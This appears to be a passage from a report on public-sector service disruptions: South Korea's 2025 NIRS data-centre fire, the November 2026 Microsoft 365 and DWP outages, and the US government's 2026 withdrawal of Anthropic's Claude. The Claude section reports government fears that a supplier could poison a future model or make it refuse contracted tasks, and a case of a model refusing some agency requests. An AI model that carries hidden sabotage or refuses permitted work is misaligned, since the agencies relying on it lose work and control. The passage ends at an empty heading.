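| Date | Days after the fire | Systems working | Total counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 3 | 73 | 647 | 11.3% |
| 2 October | 6 | 110 | 647 | 17.0% |
| 9 October | 13 | 193 | 709 | 27.2% |
| 15 October | 19 | 309 | 709 | 43.6% |
| 17 October | 21 | 357 | 709 | 50.4% |
| 14 November | 49 | At least 693 | 709 | At least 97.7% |
| 30 December | 95 | 709 | 709 | 100% |

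The increase in the total from 647 to 709 systems makes progress in early October look slower than it was. The 193 systems working on 9 October were 27.2% of the new total, but would have been 29.8% of the old one.

On 28 September the interior ministry said recovery would take at least two weeks. A day later it estimated about four weeks for the 96 destroyed systems, two to obtain equipment and two to rebuild, and one to two weeks for the others. After 13 days, little more than a quarter of all systems were working. Many of the systems still down had not burned. Soot had reached other rooms on the fifth floor, and one of those rooms had no power until 11 October.

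Later estimates, made after engineers had seen the damage, were much more accurate. In mid-October the interior minister aimed to restore the systems from the destroyed room by about 20 November, and all 693 systems that stayed in Daejeon were working by 14 November. A ministry that had relied on the first estimate and arranged two weeks of paper forms would have run out of them long before its system came back.

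The remaining 16 systems had to move to Daegu, to a cloud that the government runs with private companies. The cabinet did not approve the money for 15 of these moves until 11 November, more than six weeks after the fire. 세계일보's *국정자원 행정시스템 709개 모두 복구* reports that 13 systems in Daegu were working by 14 November, which would leave only three. (It gives the number for Daejeon as 639, probably a misprint of 693, since 693, 13 and 3 add up to 709.) The last three supported remote-working offices and mobile access to government systems, so the public was without its most important services for less than the full 95 days.

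The count of restored systems also overstated the recovery. The Asia Business Daily's *309 National Information Resources Service Systems Restored After Fire* lists the mining registration website as restored, although people still could not use it to apply for mining rights.

### Repairing the most important systems first

NIRS sorted its systems into four grades, with Grade 1 for those whose loss would do the most damage. After the fire, the government's policy was to restore Grades 1 and 2 first, but Grade 2 was only slightly ahead of Grade 3 three weeks later. On 17 October, 77.5% of Grade 1 systems were working, compared with 60.3% of Grade 2, 55.9% of Grade 3 and 40.9% of Grade 4, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*.

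Engineers restored 48 systems between 15 and 17 October, but none of them was among the nine Grade 1 systems still down. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports the later explanation from the Board of Audit and Inspection, the national audit office. The centre's manual did not set a target recovery time for each grade, so staff concentrated on the worst-damaged rooms rather than on the most important systems. Of 58 systems that should have had the highest priority, 12 took more than three weeks to restore, and 10 of those took more than four.

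Repairing room by room has some merit, because servers cannot restart without power and cleaning one room brings back dozens of systems at once. With a list of target recovery times, engineers would still have known which few systems to rebuild elsewhere without waiting for their rooms to be repaired.

The grades were also faulty. They depended mainly on the number of users, and the government has since accepted that they ranked some systems that protect life and safety too low. The system for managing organs, tissue and blood has far fewer users than a popular website, but a hospital cannot wait three weeks for it. The new ranking accounts for how much harm an interruption would do, whether other systems depend on the service and whether people have another way to get it.

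### A backup copy and a standby system

A backup is a copy of the data, while a standby system is a second set of computers that already has the data and software and can take over the service. After a fire, an office with only a backup still has to find servers, install the programs, load the data and reconnect everything. The committee distinguishes four arrangements, and South Korea's new rules assign one to each grade.

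| Arrangement | What the second site holds | What staff do after a fire | Target recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-site backup (A4) | A stored copy of the data | Obtain servers, install software, load the data | 3 weeks |
| Storage replication (A3) | Data at most minutes old | Start the system on other servers | 1 to 5 days |
| Standby system (A2) | Recent data and servers ready to start | Switch over | 3 to 12 hours |
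| Dual operation (A1) | A second system already running | Little or nothing | 1 hour |

Few systems in Daejeon had anything beyond a backup. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* cites government figures obtained by a member of parliament: 28 of the 647 systems had a standby server, none of them among the 96 destroyed, and 19 had storage replication. The auditors counted 54 of 709 systems with some form of disaster recovery. Staff used only seven of these disaster recovery setups after the fire, according to 김 in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*. Some of the others may have belonged to undamaged systems that were easier to restart in place.

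Of 690 backup installations, 237 were in the same room as the original. In some cases the fire destroyed both, a simple common-cause failure.

The fire also destroyed G-Drive, an online store where officials kept their working files. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup because it ran on large, slow storage that the centre did not copy. The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* reports 125,000 users, while figures reported a day earlier were about 191,000 officials in 74 agencies. The Ministry of Personnel Management reportedly kept all its work there. Approved documents and reports should have survived in a separate records system, but drafts and notes that existed only on G-Drive were lost and had still not been restored when the government announced 100% recovery.

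A backup would still have been necessary with a standby. If an official deletes a folder by mistake, a standby that mirrors the original deletes it too, and only an older copy can restore it. The committee therefore requires backups even for systems with a standby.

Cost explains part of the gap. The committee's plan budgets 212 billion won for dual operation of 13 systems and 94 billion won for storage replication of 121. Dual operation therefore costs about 16 billion won per system, and replication less than 1 billion. No government would pay the higher price for 15,000 systems. Indecision also contributed. One agency asked NIRS for a standby for a Grade 1 system in March 2024, and NIRS refused the next month because it had not settled its policy. Builders had finished a backup centre in the city of Gongju in May 2023, but it was not operating when the fire broke out. Lee reports that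 25.1 billion won set aside for its equipment in 2024 went unspent.

### How people worked without the systems

The fire came just before Chuseok, a major holiday when many people send parcels. 서울신문's *또 먹통될라…행정·공공 전산망 50개, 민간 클라우드로 옮긴다* (2026) shows notices taped to certificate machines in an underground station and to a post office cash machine. Families had trouble booking cremations, and companies could not use the state's online procurement system. The Ministry of Justice told people who needed immigration certificates to visit an office, and waived the fee. The national statistics agency restored part of its main website and temporarily posted recent press releases and contact numbers there and on social media.

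Officials lost their email as well as their files. The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports that they used private messaging services instead. This kept people in touch but put government business on services the state did not control.

The best-measured fallback was in public health, where the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency lost the system through which doctors and laboratories report infections. The agency took the most urgent reports by telephone. Within 24 hours it had set up forms on Naver, a private online service, where local health centres could enter cases of less urgent diseases. When the system returned on 28 October, health centres had three weeks to enter the official notifications they had collected during the outage. The agency then compared the figures for 21 diseases. The forms had recorded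 3,913 cases and the restored system 4,098, a gap of less than 5% that probably reflects later laboratory results.

This worked because the agency mainly needed totals, which it could collect with a short form that left out names. A benefits office cannot work that way because it has to know who the applicant is and what that person has already received, and that information is in the databases that have stopped.

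An AI agent would face the same obstacle, even on undamaged servers in another city. If it could not reach the resident register or confirm a person's identity, it could not safely decide anything. A fire could also permanently destroy an agent's records of unfinished cases, as the 2025 fire destroyed G-Drive, and staff would not know which payments the agent had already made. Counter staff in 2025 still did this work themselves, so their experience is a poor guide to how offices would cope if staff had lost practice.

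### What police and auditors found

Soon after the fire, an NIRS official told reporters that the workers had shut off the power before disconnecting the cables (The Korea Times, 2025). The audit, published on 7 September 2026, found that they had switched off only one of eight circuit breakers and had not properly insulated the cables they removed. The companies that won the contract had passed the work down a chain of subcontractors to two firms not registered for electrical work. NIRS knew that outside workers were coming but did not check who they were.

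In October 2024 the centre had also written instructions for a battery fire, but they stayed on one official's computer and never reached the staff. Under the instructions, staff were supposed to cut the power to the server room and deliver waterproof sheets, but they had done neither by the time firefighters arrived. Staff asked the firefighters not to use water because they feared it would damage the equipment. In 2024 NIRS had refused to let fire inspectors into its server rooms, including 7-1, saying the rooms were a security zone.

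Police referred 19 people, including the head of NIRS, to prosecutors on suspicion of causing the fire through negligence. The auditors recorded 18 failings and asked for disciplinary action against four people. They also rejected NIRS's damage estimate of 59.7 billion won, and a study for the auditors put the figure at 351.1 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). Much of the difference is probably because the higher figure includes the cost to society.

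The committee looked beyond the night of the fire and found that NIRS ran the machines and each ministry ran its own software, but no one was responsible for the overall risk. Better-trained electricians might have prevented this fire, but a flood or an earthquake could still have stopped the 709 systems because they were in the same building and lacked standbys.

### Reforms a year later

Parliament approved 343.4 billion won in the 2026 budget for disaster recovery and for gradually moving systems out of Daejeon, and another 49 billion won for equipment and cloud services. By early October 2026, the government had written most of the new rules, but the standby systems were not yet in place.

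| Measure | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Separate the lithium batteries from the servers in Daejeon | Completed in January |
| Stricter rules on batteries, backups and recovery times | In force since February and April |
| Rank about 15,000 systems again, by their effect on the public | Completed in August |
| Separate batteries at 56 other sites that break the rules | Recommended in May, not finished |
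| Move 50 simpler systems to private clouds | Under way, due by March 2027 |
| Dual operation for 13 vital systems | Work starting, due by mid-2027 |
| Copy the data of 121 other Daejeon systems in real time | Due by mid-2027 |
| Dual operation for the other top-ranked systems | Due between 2028 and 2030 |
| Close the Daejeon centre | Due by 2030 |

The number of systems in the top grade, A1, is still changing. *공공 정보시스템 1만5000여개 등급 전면 개편…정부24 등 73개 '국가핵심' 지정* (김, 2026) gives 73 in August, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems* gives 76 in October. These systems will be required to recover within one hour, but most cannot do so yet. The 13 vital systems, which include resident registration and an ambulance system, are already behind the February plan, which called for them to be built in 2026. A headline listed with *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템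 안정성 강화한다* (한, 2026) reports that a tender for the disaster-recovery work failed because only one company bid.

The recovery-time targets are in dispute. The interior ministry told the committee's task force that the proposed times suited private clouds, but that older systems needed longer because staff might first have to choose a site and move equipment. One task-force member replied that 12 hours for a standby system was too slow by cloud standards. The member added that the government could not meet even the ministry's times if it had to buy new servers through its normal purchasing process.

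The plan would move everything except classified data towards private clouds. The task force behind it argues that NIRS, with about 300 officials and 1,000 contract workers, lacks the expertise of large technology companies, and that private data centres have followed stricter battery rules since 2022. Both points are reasonable, but the task force included executives from Naver Cloud, KT Cloud and NHN Cloud, which could gain business from this advice. The 2022 fire that led to the stricter rules was also in a private data centre.

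Agencies must now switch their A1 and A2 systems over to the standby once a year as a drill, 김 reports in *국정자원 대전센터 2030년 폐쇄…정부 정보시스템 재해복구체계 전면 강화*. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-owned electricity company, already tests its standby by cutting the power to its headquarters without warning. It told the committee that such drills interrupt the service, so they happen only if the head of the organisation insists.

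## Two outages of November 2026: Microsoft 365 and Britain's benefits department

On 12 November 2026, a fault at Microsoft cut off email for organisations around the world for almost 24 hours. Two weeks later, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits, took down many of its online services after detecting an attack. There is no sign that either outage began with a fault in an AI system. They matter for AI agents mainly because somebody has to decide when an agent may start acting again after an outage.

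### How one hidden defect stopped email worldwide

Microsoft 365 includes the email service Exchange Online, the meeting and chat program Teams, and document storage. Requests to Exchange Online pass through gateway servers. Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a defect in the Windows software on those servers, in a configuration that ordinary Windows computers do not have. A July update introduced the defect, which did no visible harm for more than three months.

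Under enough load, the defect made tasks on a server wait for one another until the server ran out of processing power and memory and stopped responding. Microsoft had missed the defect in testing because its tests used different traffic and older machines with fewer processor cores, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

On 12 November, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service for maintenance, Teams had moved its traffic onto the same gateway, and North America was at its busiest time of day. Microsoft believes the servers would have coped with this combination of ordinary conditions if the defect had not been there.

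| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online uses |
| 16:20 | Users start losing access to their mailboxes |
| 19:20 | Microsoft establishes that too many servers are unavailable, and that a surge in traffic is not the cause |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers reverse the faulty change on part of the capacity |
| 16:10 | The main disruption ends, after 23 hours and 50 minutes |
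| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

The severity varied by region and by how people connected (365Fanatic, *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, 2026). Redmond writes in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026) that his own email came back after nearly 18 hours.

The system's automatic protections helped spread the failure. Whenever a server stopped responding, they moved its traffic to the servers that still worked. In a hypothetical example, ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second, and 800 arrive every second. With all ten running, each handles 80. If two stop, the other eight are at their limit of 100. If a third stops, the remaining seven receive about 114 each and fail as well.

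At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive. Traffic then moved to other regions and overloaded those too. A barrier meant to contain the failure did not work, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

Recovery was slow partly because servers coming back online received so much waiting traffic that they failed again, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly undo a change from months earlier. Engineers had to work through the servers in batches, taking each one out of service, restarting it, installing a fix, restarting it again and returning it to use.

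They also had trouble keeping track of their own work. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* cites internal memos, seen by Reuters, that describe more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate Teams chats. Microsoft now plans to divide the gateway into smaller sections and aims to resolve future incidents within an hour, a demanding target given that in November it needed three hours just to identify the type of problem.

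Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and AI tools as causes, but the outage did affect AI products. OpenAI and Anthropic, which offer connectors that let their models use a customer's Microsoft 365 account, both reported errors.

### Effects in Brazil, New Zealand and England

Lawyers in Brazil needed codes sent by email to file court documents online, and the codes were not arriving reliably. The National Council of Justice suspended procedural deadlines across the country for 12 and 13 November, according to *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. The suspension protected every lawyer who might otherwise have missed a deadline, and nobody had to prove that a code had failed to arrive.

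In Hamilton, New Zealand, residents could still pay bills at the city council's counter, but they could not pay online or submit certain applications. The council kept its online services closed over the weekend and reopened them one at a time after checks. All were running by the afternoon of Monday 16 November, more than two days after Microsoft's main disruption ended, so restoration took much longer for Hamilton's residents than Microsoft's figure suggests. The council chose to take the extra days, which was reasonable while people could still pay in person.

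NHS Supply Chain, which delivers equipment and supplies to England's health service, had delays with incoming orders and home-delivery referral forms. Its warehouses and lorries kept working. Suppliers could use a separate web portal, and staff could telephone customers. These alternatives worked because the company had lost a way of exchanging messages but still had its stock and transport.

Hospitals could not delay their work as easily as a court, which can extend deadlines by two days. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that some British hospitals cancelled operations or used paper patient records, and that the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including for cancer.

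The length of an outage also affects which fallback makes sense. An office might wait out a two-hour outage but bring out paper forms if it expects to lose a whole day. On 20 November, Japan's digital minister asked Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary for faster information about the extent and likely duration of future failures.

The Microsoft outage came amid trouble at Amazon's cloud service, a bank and an airline, and a nationwide halt to flights in the United States. Rob Karas of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect essential computer systems, said on 18 November that his team had compared one week that month with the previous 52 weeks and found outages only "up a little bit" (MeriTalk, 2026). His comparison therefore does not cover the rest of the month or the attack on DWP. A count of outages also gives little idea of their size, and one failure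 at Microsoft can stop more offices than hundreds of local faults.

### Why DWP disconnected its own services

DWP's security team noticed suspicious activity on Thursday 26 November, and the department disconnected some services from the internet, according to the Czech news site Volný. People could no longer use the online portals for the State Pension, Universal Credit or Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. Two days later, the department confirmed that someone had deliberately tried to access its systems without authorisation. According to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said officials had followed "a well-rehearsed plan".

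Disconnecting a service keeps out claimants as well as attackers. In IT Pro's *DWP cyber attack*, Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio said that disconnection is the only safe option when an organisation cannot be sure how far an attacker has moved through its network. He added that such shutdowns are often a symptom of "limited containment". With strong barriers between parts of the network, officials might have been able to close one part and leave the rest open. Illumio sells software that divides networks this way, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, but the reasoning is sound.

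The stopping time was short because DWP disconnected the services on the same day it noticed the activity. The detection time is unknown because the government has not said how the attackers got in, what weakness they used or how long they had been there.

### Why payments continued, and what people did without the website

DWP continued to make its regular payments, which number about 2.5 million a day and are worth some £1.3 billion. The department has not given a technical reason why they continued, but the most likely one is that the payment systems can run without the public websites. Regular payments also usually require no new information from the recipient, unlike new claims or changes of circumstances.

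The separation was not complete. Self-employed people on Universal Credit have to report their earnings by a deadline, and the department promised to contact anyone whose payments might be affected because they had missed it. Some people also said they had not been paid. The department saw no sign that the attack was the cause and said that a small number of payments have problems on any day.

Governments could lose this protection if they handed more of the payment process to AI agents. An agent that recalculated every benefit from live records before each payment would need those records, the login service and its own model to be working that day. If officials kept a recent list of approved payments on a separate system, they could pay most people without the agent, though some amounts would be out of date.

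For anything else, people had to telephone or visit a Jobcentre, one of the department's local offices. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* asks people to call only if their problem is urgent, and promises to backdate delayed new claims where appropriate. The department would not sanction people (cut their benefits) if the attack made them miss an appointment or kept them from updating their details. Sanctions it had already processed still applied.

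Like Brazil's suspension of deadlines, these promises protected people from penalties for something they could not control. Backdating preserves the total someone receives, but the money comes too late for this week's rent, so urgent cases still needed staff. The helplines kept their normal hours and were closed over the first weekend.

On Monday 30 November, DWP moved extra staff to the telephones. LBC gives the number as 600 and Volný as 1,400, and neither explains the difference. The move took those staff away from their usual jobs, so the attack also created a backlog in work unrelated to the websites. The PCS trade union called for all jobcentres to close because staff who had lost access to some systems could not carry out necessary security checks.

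### Restoration by early December

Universal Credit's online platform returned on Wednesday 2 December, six days after the shutdown. About 8.4 million people were receiving the benefit in August. Existing claimants could update their online accounts again, but LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack* reports that new claimants still had to prove their identity by telephone or in person.

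About a day later, the department restored the online platforms for the State Pension and child maintenance, and people could again apply for Pension Credit, a benefit for pensioners on low incomes. It warned that full service had not yet returned and that access might be intermittent, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*. The department did not mention the Personal Independence Payment portal in its announcement.

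DWP declined to predict when everything would be back, arguing that reopening too quickly could create a much greater risk for the public. This was a good reason for caution, because an attacker might still have access to a system that looks repaired. But without even a rough estimate, Jobcentres and charities could not tell how long they would need extra help. South Korea's ministries had the opposite problem after the Daejeon fire, when officials gave early estimates that were far too short.

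### Whether AI helped the attackers

Ministers have linked the attack to AI but have published no evidence. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, compares several official statements from 30 November. Burnham first told a parliamentary committee that the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools, then said the government was "confirming" this. His office said only that the speed and nature "suggested" AI use. Pat McFadden, the minister in charge of DWP, said his department believed AI tools had enabled the attack.

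AI involvement is plausible but unconfirmed. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because attackers have long automated their work with ordinary scripts. "AI-enabled" could mean anything from a person asking a language model for programming help to an agent finding and exploiting weaknesses on its own. The government has not said which it means, who carried out the attack or which agency made the assessment. McFadden would not promise to publish all the findings, because technical details might help other hackers.

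### How an agent can repeat work that is already done

On 17 November, four days after its main disruption ended, Microsoft began giving some customers Copilot Autopilot, an agent with its own identity, memory and tools. It can follow up on recurring work and ask a person to review important actions. Agents like this make it more important to know what happened to unfinished tasks during an outage.

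When software sends a request and gets no reply, the request may never have arrived, it may have arrived and failed, or the other side may have carried it out and only the reply was lost. The missing reply doesn't show which of these happened. Retrying works in the first two cases if the fault has gone, but in the third an agent that retries will order or pay twice.

Eurasia Review illustrates this problem with a hospital agent that orders supplies just before a connection fails. The following version adds invented figures and the times of the Microsoft outage. At 4:15 p.m., the agent emails a supplier to order 200 boxes of surgical gloves for £10,000. The supplier accepts the order, but email fails at 4:20 and the confirmation gets stuck in a queue. The agent's record still shows "awaiting confirmation", and it is instructed to resend the order every six hours until a confirmation arrives.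 It does so at 10:15 p.m., 4:15 a.m. and 10:15 a.m. When email returns that afternoon, all three copies reach the supplier. If the supplier treats each as a new order, the hospital has bought 800 boxes for £40,000.

In the real outage, Microsoft had Exchange Online keep trying to deliver messages for 48 hours instead of 24, and all queued business email eventually arrived. This was good for ordinary correspondence, but it would also have preserved any duplicate orders. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) advised people to check that important messages they had sent during the outage had arrived. An agent needs to make a similar check before it resends anything, so that it doesn't duplicate a message that got through.

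Banning all orders after an outage would prevent duplicates, but the hospital could run out of gloves if the first order never arrived. Three precautions together make a restart safer.

A unique transaction number lets the supplier recognise a repeated order. The hospital's software numbers each order before the agent first sends it, and every copy carries the same number. If the supplier's system receives that number again, it returns the result of the first order and ships nothing more. Engineers call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

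This works only if the supplier checks the numbers and keeps them long enough. A system that deletes them after two days would treat a repeated order as new after an outage as long as DWP's. The agent must also reuse the original number when it resends an order. A language model that restarts and rereads its task might send the same order with a different number, so ordinary software outside the model should issue the numbers and keep track of them.

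**Reconciliation** means comparing the hospital's records with the supplier's before the agent resends anything. It also catches orders that staff placed by telephone during the outage, which may have no transaction number. A fallback such as telephone ordering can therefore also create duplicates, unless staff record what they did.

| Hospital's record | Supplier's record | Next step |
|---|---|---|
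| Order 4471 awaits confirmation | Accepted and dispatched | Mark as complete, do not resend |
| Order 4471 awaits confirmation | No such order | Check that the hospital still needs it and approves it, then resend as 4471 |
| Order 4471 awaits confirmation | 200 boxes ordered by telephone, no number | A person checks whether this replaced 4471 |
| Order 4471 for 200 boxes | Order 4471 for 100 boxes | A person finds out which is right |

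**Fresh authorisation** means checking that somebody still approves the action. A manager may have approved the £10,000 on Thursday, but by Monday the hospital may have borrowed gloves from elsewhere or spent the money on something more urgent. The agent's permissions may also have changed. For an expensive or irreversible action, the hospital should ask the manager again. For routine orders, ordinary software could check that the approval is recent and that the budget still covers the cost, so that staff need not reapprove thousands of small purchases.

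The Microsoft and DWP outages call for different amounts of checking. After a technical fault, an organisation mainly needs to check which actions were completed. After an attack, it may also have to check whether records and approvals are genuine, because an intruder could have changed a supplier's bank details or used an agent's login. There is no evidence that this happened at DWP, but the department would still have had to give an agent new credentials and compare its records with trusted ones before letting it move money.

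A repeated benefit payment would be harder to correct than a repeated delivery of gloves. The average payment is about £520, according to DWP's figures. If a restarted agent repeated one in a thousand of a day's payments, it would send out 2,500 duplicates worth £1.3 million. The department would then have to ask people who had done nothing wrong to return money they might already have spent.

An agent can regain its powers in stages. Hamilton's council reopened its online counters one at a time, and an office could similarly let an agent read records and prepare orders while staff still blocked it from spending. Eurasia Review proposes a test for organisations considering buying an agent. The seller simulates an order that the supplier accepts without sending a confirmation, an employee checks the order through another channel, and the seller then reconnects the agent. The agent passes if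 the hospital ends up with exactly one authorised order and the next shift can see how it happened.

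## When a supplier or a government withdraws an AI model

A public body can lose an AI model without any technical fault. The supplier may end the contract or decide that the model is unsafe, or a government may ban the supplier. The office that used the model still faces a stoppage. The largest example began on 27 February 2026, when President Donald Trump told every US federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude.

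### Why the US government ordered agencies to drop Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the main account of what went wrong. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to drop those as well. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

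Trump announced the ban in a social media post. He told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but allowed six months for "Agencies like the Department of War". About an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that might sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until 1 September, to remove the company's products.

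Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The government mainly argued that a private company should have no veto over lawful military operations. In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael added the technical concern that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more generally that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

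Lin found in August that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Michael had already dropped the claim about interference during an operation from his court statement of 24 March, two days before her first ruling. The government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before delivery. This argument is stronger because a company without access to a deployed model can still change the next one. The Pentagon tests each new model before approving it, but a test reveals only the behaviour that its questions bring out.

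### Two courts and two results

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the label in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| 26 March | Lin, in California, blocks the measures before her while the case continues |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the label under the second law |
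| 27 August | Lin rules the measures unlawful |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the label under the second law by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks all the judges of that court to rehear the case |

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, without first giving the company a chance to respond. She pointed out that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the formal designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

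The Washington judges accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). They had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), but held that the law before them depended on what Anthropic did, not on its reasons.

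Together the rulings let the Pentagon exclude Claude while leaving other agencies free to use it. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the question was still open, and Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed similar rulings before (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

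Government offices may not return to a model even if its supplier wins in court. In her March order, Lin (2026) wrote that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers by lawful means. She also delayed the order for seven days, so the ban on civilian agencies lasted about five weeks. An office that had found a replacement by then had little reason to switch back while the case continued.

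### What agencies replaced and how long it took

Several civilian agencies acted within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the General Services Administration removed it from USAi, a platform that offers AI models to other agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March.

| Public body | Reported use of Claude | Replacement | Time |
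|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | Internal chatbot, StateChat | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | About a week |
| Treasury | Writing code, about 100 engineers | OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini | About a week |
| Health and Human Services | General assistant for staff | ChatGPT and Gemini | Days to announce; full switch not reported |
| Pentagon | Coding, searching data, military operations | Several models, plus some work by hand | More than six months |

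A Treasury spokesman told FedScoop that the move "has proceeded easily". Reuters' *US State Department switches to OpenAI* reports that health officials pointed staff to other approved tools. The training data for the State Department's new model ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than that of the Claude model it replaced, according to Nextgov/FCW (2026). That gap includes the November 2024 US presidential election, so the new model could not answer questions about the result unless someone supplied it.

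The Pentagon had a harder task because Claude had until recently been the only AI model it allowed in classified settings. Michael told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised how much they depended on one supplier.

Pentagon users and managers expected replacing Claude to be slow. On 17 March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start replacing the products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reports that some users thought full replacement could take that long. An official told Air Force Times (2026) that staff had gone back to searching some large datasets by hand in Excel. Another official said developers were frustrated at losing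 Claude's coding tool but should not have relied on a single tool.

After the September ruling, a Pentagon spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). That was far sooner than 18 months, but the two figures measure different things, because an office can stop using a tool on schedule and still lack a good replacement. The department has not published how much work it moved to other models, returned to staff or dropped.

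The six-month phase-out was valuable because the old model kept working while people looked for another. It also gave Anthropic an argument against the government. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic told the court that the Pentagon was demanding months of further service from a supplier it called a danger. The Pentagon could answer that cutting off the model during a military operation would have been more dangerous.

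The ban also affected offices that had never bought Claude themselves. One of Anthropic's partners switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Lin that contractors had little guidance on what to do with products that contained Claude. Hegseth had publicly forbidden military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. But government lawyers later told the court that contractors could use Claude for other customers, and even as a general tool for writing military software, according to the legal analysis *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then some companies had already started looking for ways out of their contracts.

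These cases are encouraging about chatbots and coding assistants, but they offer little evidence about delegating public decisions to AI. In the reported civilian uses, Claude only helped staff, who could carry on with another tool or without one.

### What replacing a model involves

Replacing the model can be the quickest part of the change. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that the replacement takes minutes on a classified network, but that retraining the people who rely on the model takes much longer. Replacing an agent involves at least three more tasks.

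The first step after replacing a model is to test the agent's instructions and tools again. Staff usually adjust the written instructions until one particular model follows them well, and another model may interpret them differently. Suppose a payment program expects dates with the day first. If the new model writes the month first, a payment due on 3 April goes out on 4 March, and the program reports no error because both dates are valid.

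Security approval can take much longer. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it was cleared to support top-secret work. A replacement supplier that already has clearance avoids that wait, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers still test each new model. They give it tasks that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models.

Staff also have to find out how the new model treats old cases. In an invented example, a benefits office tests both models on 1,000 closed cases with known answers. The old model gets 960 right and the new one gets 970, because it corrects 35 of the old mistakes but makes 25 new ones. If all 25 concern foster parents, people in that group who used to get correct decisions will now get wrong ones, while officials keep looking for the old model's mistakes.

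Even two versions of a model from the same supplier can behave differently. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic had a separate version with fewer restrictions for national security users, and worked with the agency to fix the problem. A public body that switches models in a hurry might discover such refusals only when staff need an answer.

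Offices would have to do much of this work even without a dispute. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace an existing Claude model, because it cannot update one the way a company updates ordinary software. An office that keeps test cases for these routine replacements is already partly prepared to change supplier.

### Suspensions for safety

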